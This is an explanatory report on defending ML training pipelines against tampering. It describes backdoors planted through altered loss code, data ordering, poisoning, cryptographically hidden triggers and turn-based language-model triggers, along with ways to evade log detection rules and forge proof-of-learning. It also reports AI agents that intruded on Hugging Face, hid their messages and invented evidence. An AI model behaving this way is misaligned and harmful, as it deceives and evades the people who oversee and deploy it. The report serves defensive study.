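People easily forget that the live service can load the model again after release. A serving machine may do so whenever it restarts, and new machines load the model when the company needs more capacity. An attacker could therefore replace a genuine model days after it passed every check.

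Each marked copy has to be a valid file that the next step could use. If the testers upload a damaged model, the release job may reject it because it won't load, even if nobody checks the signature. The testers should also confirm that the rejection comes before loading. For a pickle file, they can include a harmless instruction that writes a line to the log. If the line appears, the code ran, even if the release job rejected the file afterwards.

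The testers then try harder cases. They submit last month's model with its genuine signature, and a model with correct weights but a different container image. To test whether the release job loads the copy it checked, they replace the model file automatically as soon as the job first reads it. They also log in with read-only access and search the descriptions of jobs, models and pipelines for signing keys.

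The company passes the test if each step rejects every replacement before loading it and accepts the genuine artifact in the same run. A rejection should also alert someone. Otherwise, if the release job keeps the old model in service, an attacker who replaces the new one every night could stop the company from updating its fraud model, and the staff might not notice for weeks.

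## What a manipulated run does to the model

A model file can pass every signature check and still be harmful if someone manipulated the run that produced it. The fraud company can test the model's behavior, but some alterations are very hard to find that way.

### What control of a run adds to control of data

Training repeats one small calculation many times. The worker takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's answers are, and adjusts the weights to make them slightly less wrong. In its simplest form, the update is:

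θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average of ∇L(θₜ, x, y) over batch t)

θₜ stands for the weights before update t, x for the details of a payment and y for its label. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the adjustment.

| Term | Where the fraud worker gets it | What an attacker could do by changing it |
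|---|---|---|
| Examples (x and y) | Payment history and the supplier's file | Teach the model a false pattern |
| Order (which examples are in batch t) | Sampling code and its random numbers | Make the model less accurate, or favour some examples over others |
| Loss (L) | Training code and the libraries it imports | Teach the model a second task alongside the first |
| Learning rate (η) | The run's parameters | Stop the model from learning, or make training unstable |
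| Starting weights (θ₀) | Random numbers, a checkpoint or a downloaded model | Pass on behaviour that someone trained into the weights earlier |

The supplier controls only some of the examples, but someone who can edit the training job can change every term. The stored data will still be correct when an investigator checks it.

An attacker can do damage by changing only the learning rate. If the attacker sets it to zero and the company starts each night's training from the previous night's checkpoint, the company will release the same model every night. The new model will score the same as the current one in the release comparison, and its accuracy will fall only as fraudsters change their methods. A learning rate that is far too high is easier to notice, because the weights overshoot and the loss usually rises.

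### Changing the loss

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed that an attacker can add one by changing only the code that calculates the loss, without ever seeing the training data, the run or the finished model. During training, the altered code makes temporary copies of some examples, adds the trigger and a false label to them, and includes the model's errors on these copies in the loss, so the model learns the attacker's task along with its normal one.

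The main experiment used an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The trigger was a pattern of nine pixels, and the false label was "hen". The classifier was right on 65.3% of ordinary pictures with or without the backdoor. The backdoored classifier labeled 99% of pictures with the pattern as "hen", compared with 0% for the clean one.

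An attacker doesn't always have to alter the input to activate a backdoor. In another experiment, a model that judged whether film reviews were favourable learned to treat reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as favourable. It did so for 98% of reviews with his name, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A fraud model could learn a similar rule about a merchant's name, and every payment to that merchant would activate the backdoor.

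Ordinary software tests wouldn't have caught the altered code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular libraries and found that their tests checked the shape of the loss (for instance, whether it was a single number or a list) but not its value. The attack did make training slower and use more memory, but an owner would notice this only if they knew how long the run should take. A company that runs the same job every night is more likely to know that.

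Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, applied the method to four open language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. The models behaved normally for their first eight replies in a conversation and gave the attacker's answer from the ninth onward. The backdoor worked on 98.1% of the later replies and appeared by mistake on fewer than 0.1% of the earlier ones, so a tester who stopped after five replies would almost certainly miss it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 2.3 percentage points and rose for three of the four models. The altered models did lose about 5% of their score on a separate test of conversation, so some of the damage was detectable.

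Language models often go through reinforcement learning as well, in which the model tries answers and a program or another model rewards the good ones. Changing the reward has much the same effect as changing the loss. *BackFlush* (2026) lists a corrupted reward function as one way to plant backdoors, along with altered fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights. A mistake in the reward can also change what a model learns.

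### Changing only the order

The order of the training examples affects the final weights even when the model sees all of the examples, because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Batch A moves it halfway from its current value to 1, and batch B moves it halfway from its current value to −1. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25, whereas if B comes first, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

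Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general formula for N updates, which in simplified notation is:

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼgₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches came earlier, so an attacker who controls the order can influence it. In the one-weight example, the first sum is zero, so the entire result comes from the second term. Because that term is multiplied by η², cutting the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 shrinks the effect of the swap from 0.25 to 0.0001. An attacker therefore usually needs to control many updates.

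Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The attacker used a smaller model, trained on the same batches, to estimate which examples were difficult, then sorted the batches by those estimates. This didn't require access to the target model.

| What the attacker changed | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
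| Nothing | 95.5% | 90.5% |
| The order of whole batches | 99.6% | 78.2% |
| Which pictures went into each batch | 17.4% | 26.1% |

The second row is more worrying than the third because, judging by the loss on the training pictures, training appears to go unusually well. Only a test on new pictures would show the drop of 12 percentage points. The effect varied with the task and the set-up. Reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than two points on a set of news articles, and sometimes improved it. On CIFAR-10, the same attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the software drew new batches on each pass through the data.

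They also planted a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled pictures. Changing the order wasn't enough, so the attacker had to repeat some pictures and leave others out, choosing ones that would move the weights in nearly the same direction as pictures with the trigger. The best version made the model give the attacker's answer on 91% of pictures with the trigger when the attacker had access to the model, and on 68% without access. Ordinary poisoned pictures achieved more than 99%. The trigger in these results was a flag-like pattern, and a set of white lines that altered the picture by the same amount worked much less well. Accuracy on normal pictures barely changed.

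An attacker who can already edit the loss has little reason to use this method. It is more useful to someone who controls only the storage system or the software that picks examples, because an audit of the dataset would find nothing wrong.

### How much poisoned data is enough

An attacker who can only add training data may need very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At every size they tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

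Experiments showed a similar pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, so the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. A company that accepts a supplier's file as long as less than 1% of it looks wrong could let in nearly 10,000 bad records per million.

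But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

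Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights to operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the original text and kept the rest of the training clean, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company's name. For 92.7% of requests with this trigger, the largest model tried to download and run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. General benchmark scores were almost the same as for clean models, at 58.5% and 58.3%.

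The backdoor became more effective as the models grew, which is a bad sign for larger models, but these models were smaller than the largest in the 2025 study. The number of documents needed also seems to depend on the behaviour. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, and that figure comes from a single run. The 250-document result is good evidence against relying on percentages, but it shouldn't be used as a threshold for other attacks. Neither study shows how many false labels a fraud model would need, since fraud models are much smaller and learn from tables.

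Attackers can also poison reinforcement learning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a small amount of poisoned data rewarded a model for harmful answers when a trigger was present and penalized it for refusing. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning made an existing backdoor harder to notice. Planting the backdoor had made two coding models worse at ordinary tasks. A short period of reinforcement learning restored their performance, but the backdoor still worked almost as well as before. A team that saw the scores recover might wrongly conclude that it had fixed the model.

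A company that starts from someone else's weights can also inherit a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that persist when a customer fine-tunes the model and others that appear only afterwards. Testing a downloaded model before fine-tuning would miss the second kind, so the company has to test again once its own training is complete.

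### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no examination, however clever, would reveal. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

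They proved two main results, which protect the backdoor from different kinds of tester.

| | Tester can only send inputs and see answers | Tester can read all the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain simple networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden signature check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
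| What the tester can't do | Find any input on which the altered and original models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse | Certain problems about grids of points (lattices) or hidden patterns in data are too hard for any efficient program |

The first backdoor uses digital signatures, like those on the fraud company's models. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and it gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, so no practical amount of testing will activate the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the part that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it.

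The second backdoor is hidden even from someone who reads the weights. The trainer uses the correct algorithm and data, but draws the network's random features from a specially prepared source whose numbers look random to anyone without the key. Proving that the right program ran on the right data would therefore not rule out this backdoor unless someone also checked where the random numbers came from.

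This second result covers networks whose first layer is set at random and then left untrained. Most modern networks train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive that, and call the result a proof of concept. The backdoor is also hard for the attacker to keep to themselves, because anyone who sees an input before and after the secret change can work out the change and apply it to other inputs.

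They also proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it, which would preserve a backdoor. A company that retrained such a model would probably become suspicious, though, because the model wouldn't learn anything new.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve this level of secrecy. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Poisoning can't plant a trigger that is too complicated to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

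This limit does not apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly, which is the clearest theoretical difference between controlling a run and controlling its labels. In practice, a defender may still struggle against poisoned labels, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples with the trigger. The fraud company might have none until criminals had used the backdoor often enough for someone to notice.

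### Which checks reveal which changes

Large-scale damage is the easiest to see. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a known share of corrupted material, ε, and compared them with clean models. They measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It followed an approximate power law:

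increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and they varied with model size and training length. The more text an attacker corrupts, the worse the model performs on clean text. But Halder and colleagues corrupted a larger share of the text than a backdoor usually needs, and they didn't test for backdoors.

The training log is weaker evidence if the attacker controls the code that writes it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that altered model code can train a model for an extra objective and leave it out of the reported loss.

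| Change | Loss during training | Accuracy on new cases | Targeted evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large amounts of bad data | Often visible | Usually visible | Can show which cases suffer most |
| Learning rate far too high | Usually visible | Usually visible | Rarely needed |
| Learning rate of zero | Visible as a lack of progress | May look normal at first | Visible on recent kinds of fraud |
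| Harmful order of clean data | May look better than normal | Visible if the damage is large | Can show which cases suffer most |
| Backdoor added through data, loss or starting weights | Usually hidden | Usually hidden | Visible if the test includes the trigger |
| Changed reward or penalty | Depends on the change | Often hidden | Visible if the test measures the affected behaviour |
| Cryptographic backdoor | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden without the attacker's key |

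A targeted evaluation tests a particular kind of case or behaviour. For the fraud model, testers might examine payments to new merchants or payments just below a spending limit. They should run the model with the same software and settings as the live service, because *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes models that pass an audit and misbehave only after the owner turns on a standard speed optimisation.

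### A trigger in 1 of 100,000 fraud cases

Suppose an attacker's trigger appears naturally in 1 of every 100,000 fraud cases, and the release job tests the model on 10,000 randomly chosen ones. The chance that the test includes at least one case with the trigger is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

About nine times out of ten, the test won't contain a single relevant case. Even if it does, one extra miss will be hard to notice, because a model that catches 90% of fraud misses about 1,000 of the 10,000 cases anyway, and that number varies by about 30 from one random sample to another.

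To have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the company would need about 300,000 fraud cases. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, that means collecting 300 million payments. At a million payments a day, this would take 300 days, but the model changes every night.

The trigger may be rare in the test data because it was rare in the past, and that rarity hides the backdoor during testing. But once the altered model is in service, a criminal can put the trigger in every stolen-card payment, so its past rarity doesn't limit the losses.

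Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by inventing payments instead of sampling old ones. They can run the new model and a trusted older one on the same invented payments and investigate large differences. Suppose each payment has 20 fields with ten possible values each. Testers can easily invent enough payments to try every combination of values in any three fields, which takes at least 1,000, but doing the same for any nine fields takes at least a billion. This is therefore a good way to look for simple triggers, such as a merchant combined with a country, but it offers little protection against complicated ones.

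The company can also measure what its tests miss. In the copy of the pipeline, testers train a model to give an agreed score to payments from an invented merchant, once by altering the data and once by altering the loss. They then record whether the training log, the accuracy test or the targeted evaluation reveals the change. They should also train several unaltered models with different random seeds to learn how much the results normally vary. If none of these checks detects the planted behaviour, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that nobody has altered it.

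### How often attackers have altered real models

Most of the best-documented attacks on training systems had aims other than changing the model. The Kubeflow and ShadowRay attackers mined cryptocurrency, and the malicious Lightning and LiteLLM packages collected credentials. Researchers reported no altered models in those cases, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The closest case is ByteDance's claim that an intern tampered with training code, but the company alleged disruption, not the planting of hidden behaviour in a model that people then used.

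Attackers in these cases had the access they would need to replace a stored model. Hawkins and his colleagues replaced stored models in tests for clients, which shows that this step is practical too. These examples don't show how often criminals or spies have done it.

The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because victims are much more likely to notice other kinds of attack. Stolen computing power appears on a bill, and stolen credentials may set off an alarm when used, but an altered model may look normal in every routine test. If attackers had altered models at ten companies, and each company had a 5% chance of finding out, the chance that none of them would know is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A company that did find out might not announce it.

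Testers should therefore report that altering a model has been shown to be possible, but that how often it happens is unknown. The fraud company doesn't need a better estimate to decide what to fix first, because an intruder who can edit the training job can also steal its credentials and computing time, and those thefts are common.

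## Detecting manipulation and proving how a model was trained

A backdoored model may pass every routine test, so the fraud company also needs evidence about the training run that produced it. Logs can expose an intruder in time to stop the release. Signed records and repeated calculations can show whether the run matched the one the company approved.

### Rules that search the logs

Cloud providers log requests to their services, and security teams write detection rules that search these logs for suspicious combinations. Hawkins published rules to detect the attacks he and his colleagues carried out on clients. His SageMaker rules look for a set of requests from one identity at one network address within 24 hours.

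| Suspected attack | Requests that trigger the rule |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Listing the models, looking up one model's details, checking whether the bucket keeps old versions, and downloading a file |
| Model replacement | The same requests, plus an upload |
| Malicious start-up script | Listing the notebooks, creating a start-up script, and stopping, updating and restarting a notebook |

His Azure rule for replaced models combines similar requests, but he gives no time limit. For MLflow, he suggests searching the server's access log, which an administrator must turn on with extra options when starting the server. One search looks for the name of MLOKit, his team's attack tool. It will catch a tester who uses the tool unchanged, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the tool or writing another.

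Data scientists make the same requests in ordinary work when they list the models, download the best one, train it further and upload the result. The release job may do something similar every night. If the company exempts the release job's identity to avoid a nightly alert, an attacker who runs code as that identity is exempt too.

The rules can also miss real attacks. An attacker who already knows where a model is stored doesn't need to list the models, and one who waits two days between the download and the upload falls outside the 24-hour limit. An attacker could also split the sequence across two stolen credentials. Testers should try all of these variations, but should first check that the company logs individual file downloads and uploads, because AWS doesn't do so by default.

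The fraud company could write a more precise rule by comparing uploads with training runs. Every new file in the release folder should match a run in the orchestrator's history and come from the nightly worker's identity. A model uploaded there by the notebook user at noon would fail both checks. Ordinary experiments go in a different folder, so they wouldn't trigger the rule.

### Why most alerts are false

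Suppose the fraud company's staff and jobs produce 1,000 legitimate sequences of listing, downloading and uploading a month, and a tuned version of Hawkins's rule raises an alert for 1% of them. If there is also one attack that month and the rule catches it, 10 of the 11 alerts (91%) are false, even though the rule raises no alert for 99% of legitimate sequences.

Attacks are probably much rarer than that. With one a year, the company would get 120 false alerts for each real one.

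The rule can still be useful. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, 11 alerts take less than four hours a month. But 50 rules like this one would take about 183 hours a month, more than one person's full-time job, and staff would start closing alerts without reading them.

Decoys avoid most of this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob Lee recommends planting fake credentials, identities and package registries. The fraud company could put a fake database password in the worker's environment variables, where an intruder is likely to look. Any attempt to log in with it would deserve immediate attention. Lee's article summarises the post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion, which he co-wrote, and he says readers should discount his enthusiasm for that reason.

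### How Hugging Face found its intruders

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 set off alerts in several monitoring systems. According to SANS, their early probes were each too minor for anyone to escalate. Hugging Face says it discovered the intrusion because a language model that sorts its security alerts linked several of them.

According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several systems raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face didn't combine them or raise their priority as it should have. This and the earlier account can both be true if the language model made the connection late. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spread through the internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

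Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to the logs that would record them.

| Intruder's action | Log to search |
|---|---|
| Starting a command line or download program on a worker | The worker's process log |
| Requesting tokens for other service accounts, or reading many secrets | Kubernetes audit log |
| Creating a pod with full privileges or access to the node's files | Kubernetes audit log |
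| Using a cloud credential from a new place | The cloud provider's activity log |
| Contacting an unfamiliar address | Network and domain-name logs |

Elastic advises companies to keep such alerts on even when an approved program triggers them. That is sensible for training workers, because an attacker's code runs inside an approved job. But Elastic sells these rules, and it demonstrated its alert-linking software on made-up data based on public reports, so nobody knows how many of the agents' actions its products would have caught. The agents' first success would not have appeared in the process log, because the worker read its own files without starting another program.

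### What AI added to the investigation

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. According to the summary on Schneier on Security, it recovered some of their logs from an outside machine they had used as a base and matched these with its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, so the investigators had to find the few that mattered. The evidence also contained material the agents had made up and benchmark code that looked like rootkits. SANS says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell this code from real rootkits.

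Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models hosted by other companies (Claude Opus and Fable, according to Noze). The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

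The agents had split, scrambled and compressed their messages, and a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, according to noze. A company that relied on such a search would have left the rest of the stolen credentials working.

Hugging Face and SANS recommend having a capable model tested and ready before an incident. The fraud company can test a model on the logs from its penetration tests. The testers know what they did, so the company can count how many of their steps the model reconstructs and how many it invents. The model shouldn't have permission to change anything, because the logs contain text written by an attacker, which might include instructions aimed at the model.

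None of this works if the intruder can edit the logs. The worker should send its logs to a separate account as it runs, and it should be able to add entries there but not change or delete them.

### What a provenance record can prove

A provenance record is a signed statement of which code, data, settings and identity produced an artifact. The open-source framework in-toto gives these records a standard structure, with one part identifying the artifact by its hash and another describing how it was produced. An owner can also use in-toto to specify the expected steps and who may carry out each one. A program then checks that every step took place and that its inputs match the previous step's outputs.

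SLSA, a set of security standards for building software, uses the in-toto format for its provenance records. Its levels describe how well the system that produces a record resists tampering. SLSA was designed for software packages, so a company using it for training has to add details to the record. For the fraud model, these should include hashes of the data files and any starting checkpoint, as well as the random seed and the training settings.

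The release job can then check more than a signature on the model would allow.

| Path to production | What the release job can check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributor → worker → bucket → release job | A second person approved this version of the code | A harmful change that the reviewer missed |
| Dataset supplier → worker → bucket → release job | The worker used the file that the supplier sent | False labels in that file |
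| Notebook user → worker → bucket → release job | The nightly trigger started the job | A change that the user made to the trigger's settings, unless the release job checks those too |
| Notebook user → bucket → release job | The model's hash matches a record from last night | Nothing, unless the user can also forge records |

A signature on the finished model stopped only the direct write to the bucket. The record also exposes a job that the notebook user submitted to the training worker, because it includes the identity that started the run. For the supplier's path, the record is mainly useful later, if the company discovers that a file contained false labels and needs to find every model trained on it.

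### Accurate records of a compromised run

A malicious artifact can have a genuine provenance record. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files for TanStack, a collection of libraries for building websites, and each file had a valid provenance record that named the correct repository and build process (SLSA, 2026).

The attackers proposed a code change that ran automatically inside TanStack's repository. Their code tampered with a shared cache, and the real release process later loaded the altered files. Code in those files took a login token from the build machine's memory, which let the attackers publish and sign packages as TanStack.

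The records met SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing signing keys. According to SLSA, a Level 3 system would have prevented the attackers from tampering with the cache. For a training pipeline, this is another reason to keep the signing key away from the worker and to be careful with stored step results.

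Isolation can't make a compromised run trustworthy, though. Suppose the fraud company's approved container image contains a malicious package that changes the loss during training. A separate, well-protected service records the image, the code, the data and the identity. Every entry is accurate and the signature is valid, but the model still has a backdoor. SLSA acknowledges that no policy applied to the record can solve this problem once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted process.

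The fraud company can still look for anything unusual about the run that produced the record. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages were marked as failed, and according to SLSA, an alert for packages from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. The company could set a similar alert for models from runs that failed or took much longer than usual.

### Attestation by the hardware

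If an intruder controls a machine, the company can't trust what its software reports about itself. With hardware attestation, the processor signs the report using a key that the manufacturer built into the processor.

Some NVIDIA data-centre graphics processors have a confidential-computing mode, in which they work with a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts. Before training starts, the customer's checking program sends a random number. The graphics processor returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and settings. The number proves that the report is new. The main processor produces a similar report about the virtual machine. If both reports match the approved values, the checking program releases the key to the encrypted training data.

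This is useful against a cloud administrator who wants to read the payment history, or an intruder who has altered the machine's system software. But attestation only identifies the software that started. A malicious package in the approved image is part of the approved measurement, and false labels in the supplier's file don't affect the measurement.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the main processor's part of this arrangement. Battering RAM and WireTap used a small circuit board between the processor and its DDR4 memory. TEE.fail did the same with newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, and TEE.fail used these repetitions to work out secret signing keys, which made it possible to forge attestation reports. TEE.fail showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's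 confidential computing, because a customer could receive convincing reports about a job that had no protection. Intel and AMD say these features are not meant to prevent physical attacks.

Attestation is still worth having for the fraud company, as long as it trusts the cloud provider's physical security, because someone who has stolen the notebook user's login can't attach a circuit board to a machine in the provider's building. Attestation is much weaker evidence when the trainer owns the machines and wants to convince an outsider, because the trainer can open the case and attach the board.

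*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a cheaper arrangement for graphics processors without a confidential mode. An enclave, a protected area of the main processor, recalculates some of the training steps. It stops the run if its results differ from the graphics processor's by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise signs a certificate at the end. Because the enclave is much slower than the graphics processor, it can check only a few steps, so the method is designed to catch repeated cheating and might miss a single altered step. The certificate also depends on the enclave's secrets, which the 2025 attacks targeted.

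### Proof-of-learning and its forgers

A checker can also repeat part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save regular checkpoints and a record of the data and settings used between them. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the one the trainer saved.

The method was originally meant to settle who had trained a model. A thief with only the finished weights would have to invent a training history, and the 2021 proposal argued from experiments that this would take at least as much work as real training.

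That argument failed within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge a training history with much less work than honest training takes. The forger invents the checkpoints and makes small changes to the training examples so that each checkpoint appears to lead to the next. Checkers could block early forgeries by changing the check's settings, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduced forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the work of earlier ones. It concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works.

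The forgers relied on the checker's tolerance for small differences, which it needs because two runs can differ slightly even without tampering.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into many parts, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. The discrepancies are tiny, but *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that they can accumulate over a training run into different weights.

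Researchers have since tried to reduce the tolerance or remove it. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and sets the tolerance from measured differences between honest runs. *Hawkeye* describes a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues that rounds the results of intermediate calculations so that errors can't build up. A slower approach is to make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order.

### What exact replay costs

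Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues took this last approach in *OPEN-1B* (2026). They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 graphics processors over 29.5 days, so that anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get a bit-for-bit identical result. To make this possible, they fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training examples, and the way the machines combined their results. They also published the data and a hash of the model's state after every step.

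Each random number was calculated from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so an auditor can check the random numbers too. This matters because an attacker can hide a backdoor in specially prepared ones.

On six machines, the reproducible software processed 217,500 tokens a second without hashing, compared with 1,136,000 for standard optimised software, so it was about 5.2 times slower. Hashing after every step, as in the real run, reduced the speed to 169,400 tokens a second, which is 6.7 times slower than the standard software. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by doing it on the graphics processors. They had also saved time by using less precise numbers, and after 400 billion tokens the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a standard version.

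In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduced the overhead by replaying only 1% of the updates during training. Their software also calculates a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain of records. For a model with 2 billion weights, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

| Method | Measured cost | What the result depends on |
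|---|---|---|
| Exact replay by outsiders (Donaghy and colleagues) | 5.2 times slower, or 6.7 times with hashing | Enough people replaying enough steps |
| Replay of 1% of updates during training (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The trainer being unable to forge the checking program |

Liu and Sharma report that their method detected harmful amounts of altered data almost every time, but they spread the alterations evenly over the run. Replaying 1% of updates would catch a single altered update only 1% of the time. The chance of catching at least one rises to 63% if the attacker alters 100 updates, and to 95% if the attacker alters 300. An attacker who can do enough damage in a few updates would probably escape detection.

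The assumption in the last column of the table is also strong. The checking program runs on the trainer's own machine and is disguised so that the trainer can't easily extract its keys or change it, but an intruder with root access to the worker would have plenty of time to try.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, so nobody has to trust the machine that ran it. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and they consider such methods too slow for most training.

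The fraud company's model is small, so it has the easier option of repeating the whole run. A second two-hour run on a quarter of the $40-an-hour machine costs about $20, or $7,300 a year if repeated every night. Repeating one randomly chosen night a week would cost about $1,000 a year. If both runs use the same kind of machine and the same software, the training library's deterministic mode may be enough to produce identical weights.

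The second run needs its own identity, and it should fetch the approved code and original data directly instead of taking prepared files from the artifact bucket. Otherwise it may repeat the attacker's changes and match the first run exactly. The company should also build the second container image separately. Even then, the two runs will match if the attacker's change is in the approved code or the supplier's file.

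### How many segments to repeat

A company with a larger model may be able to afford only part of the run. Suppose an auditor divides the training into 1,000 segments and repeats 50 chosen at random. If an attacker altered one segment, the chance of finding it is 50/1,000, or 5%. If the attacker altered 20, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − 50/1,000)²⁰ = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

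The auditor would need to repeat about 140 segments to have a 95% chance of catching the attacker who altered 20. To have the same chance of catching the one who altered a single segment, the auditor would need to repeat 950, nearly the whole run.

Partial audits are therefore good at exposing sustained cheating, such as a trainer skipping a tenth of the work, but offer little protection against a single well-placed change. They work better if the attacker has to repeat the change. If keeping a backdoor in the fraud model meant altering one segment every night, a 5% check would have a 95% chance of catching the attacker within 59 nights, though the altered model would have been in service for much of that time.

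The auditor has to wait for the trainer to hand over hashes of every checkpoint before choosing which segments to check, because an attacker who knows the choice in advance can tamper only with the other segments. The auditor should also confirm that each segment starts from the exact checkpoint where the previous one ended, or an attacker could swap the weights in between.

### The detection drill

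A company can have all of these controls and still not notice an attack, as shown by Hugging Face's alerts, which were not combined. In a detection drill, testers make harmless changes agreed in advance and measure how many the staff notice and how long it takes.

For the fraud company, the testers could move an image tag, replace a checkpoint, edit the nightly trigger, download and replace a model, and use the decoy password. They do this in the copy of the pipeline, which sends its logs to the same monitoring system and people as production. One manager knows the schedule and can stop the drill. The staff who respond to alerts don't know which nights the testers will act. On some nights the testers should do nothing, so that the company can count false alarms.

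A change counts as noticed only when a person has identified the affected run, so an alert that nobody opened is a miss. The testers record when they made the change, when the first alert appeared, when someone understood the alert, and when that person blocked the release.

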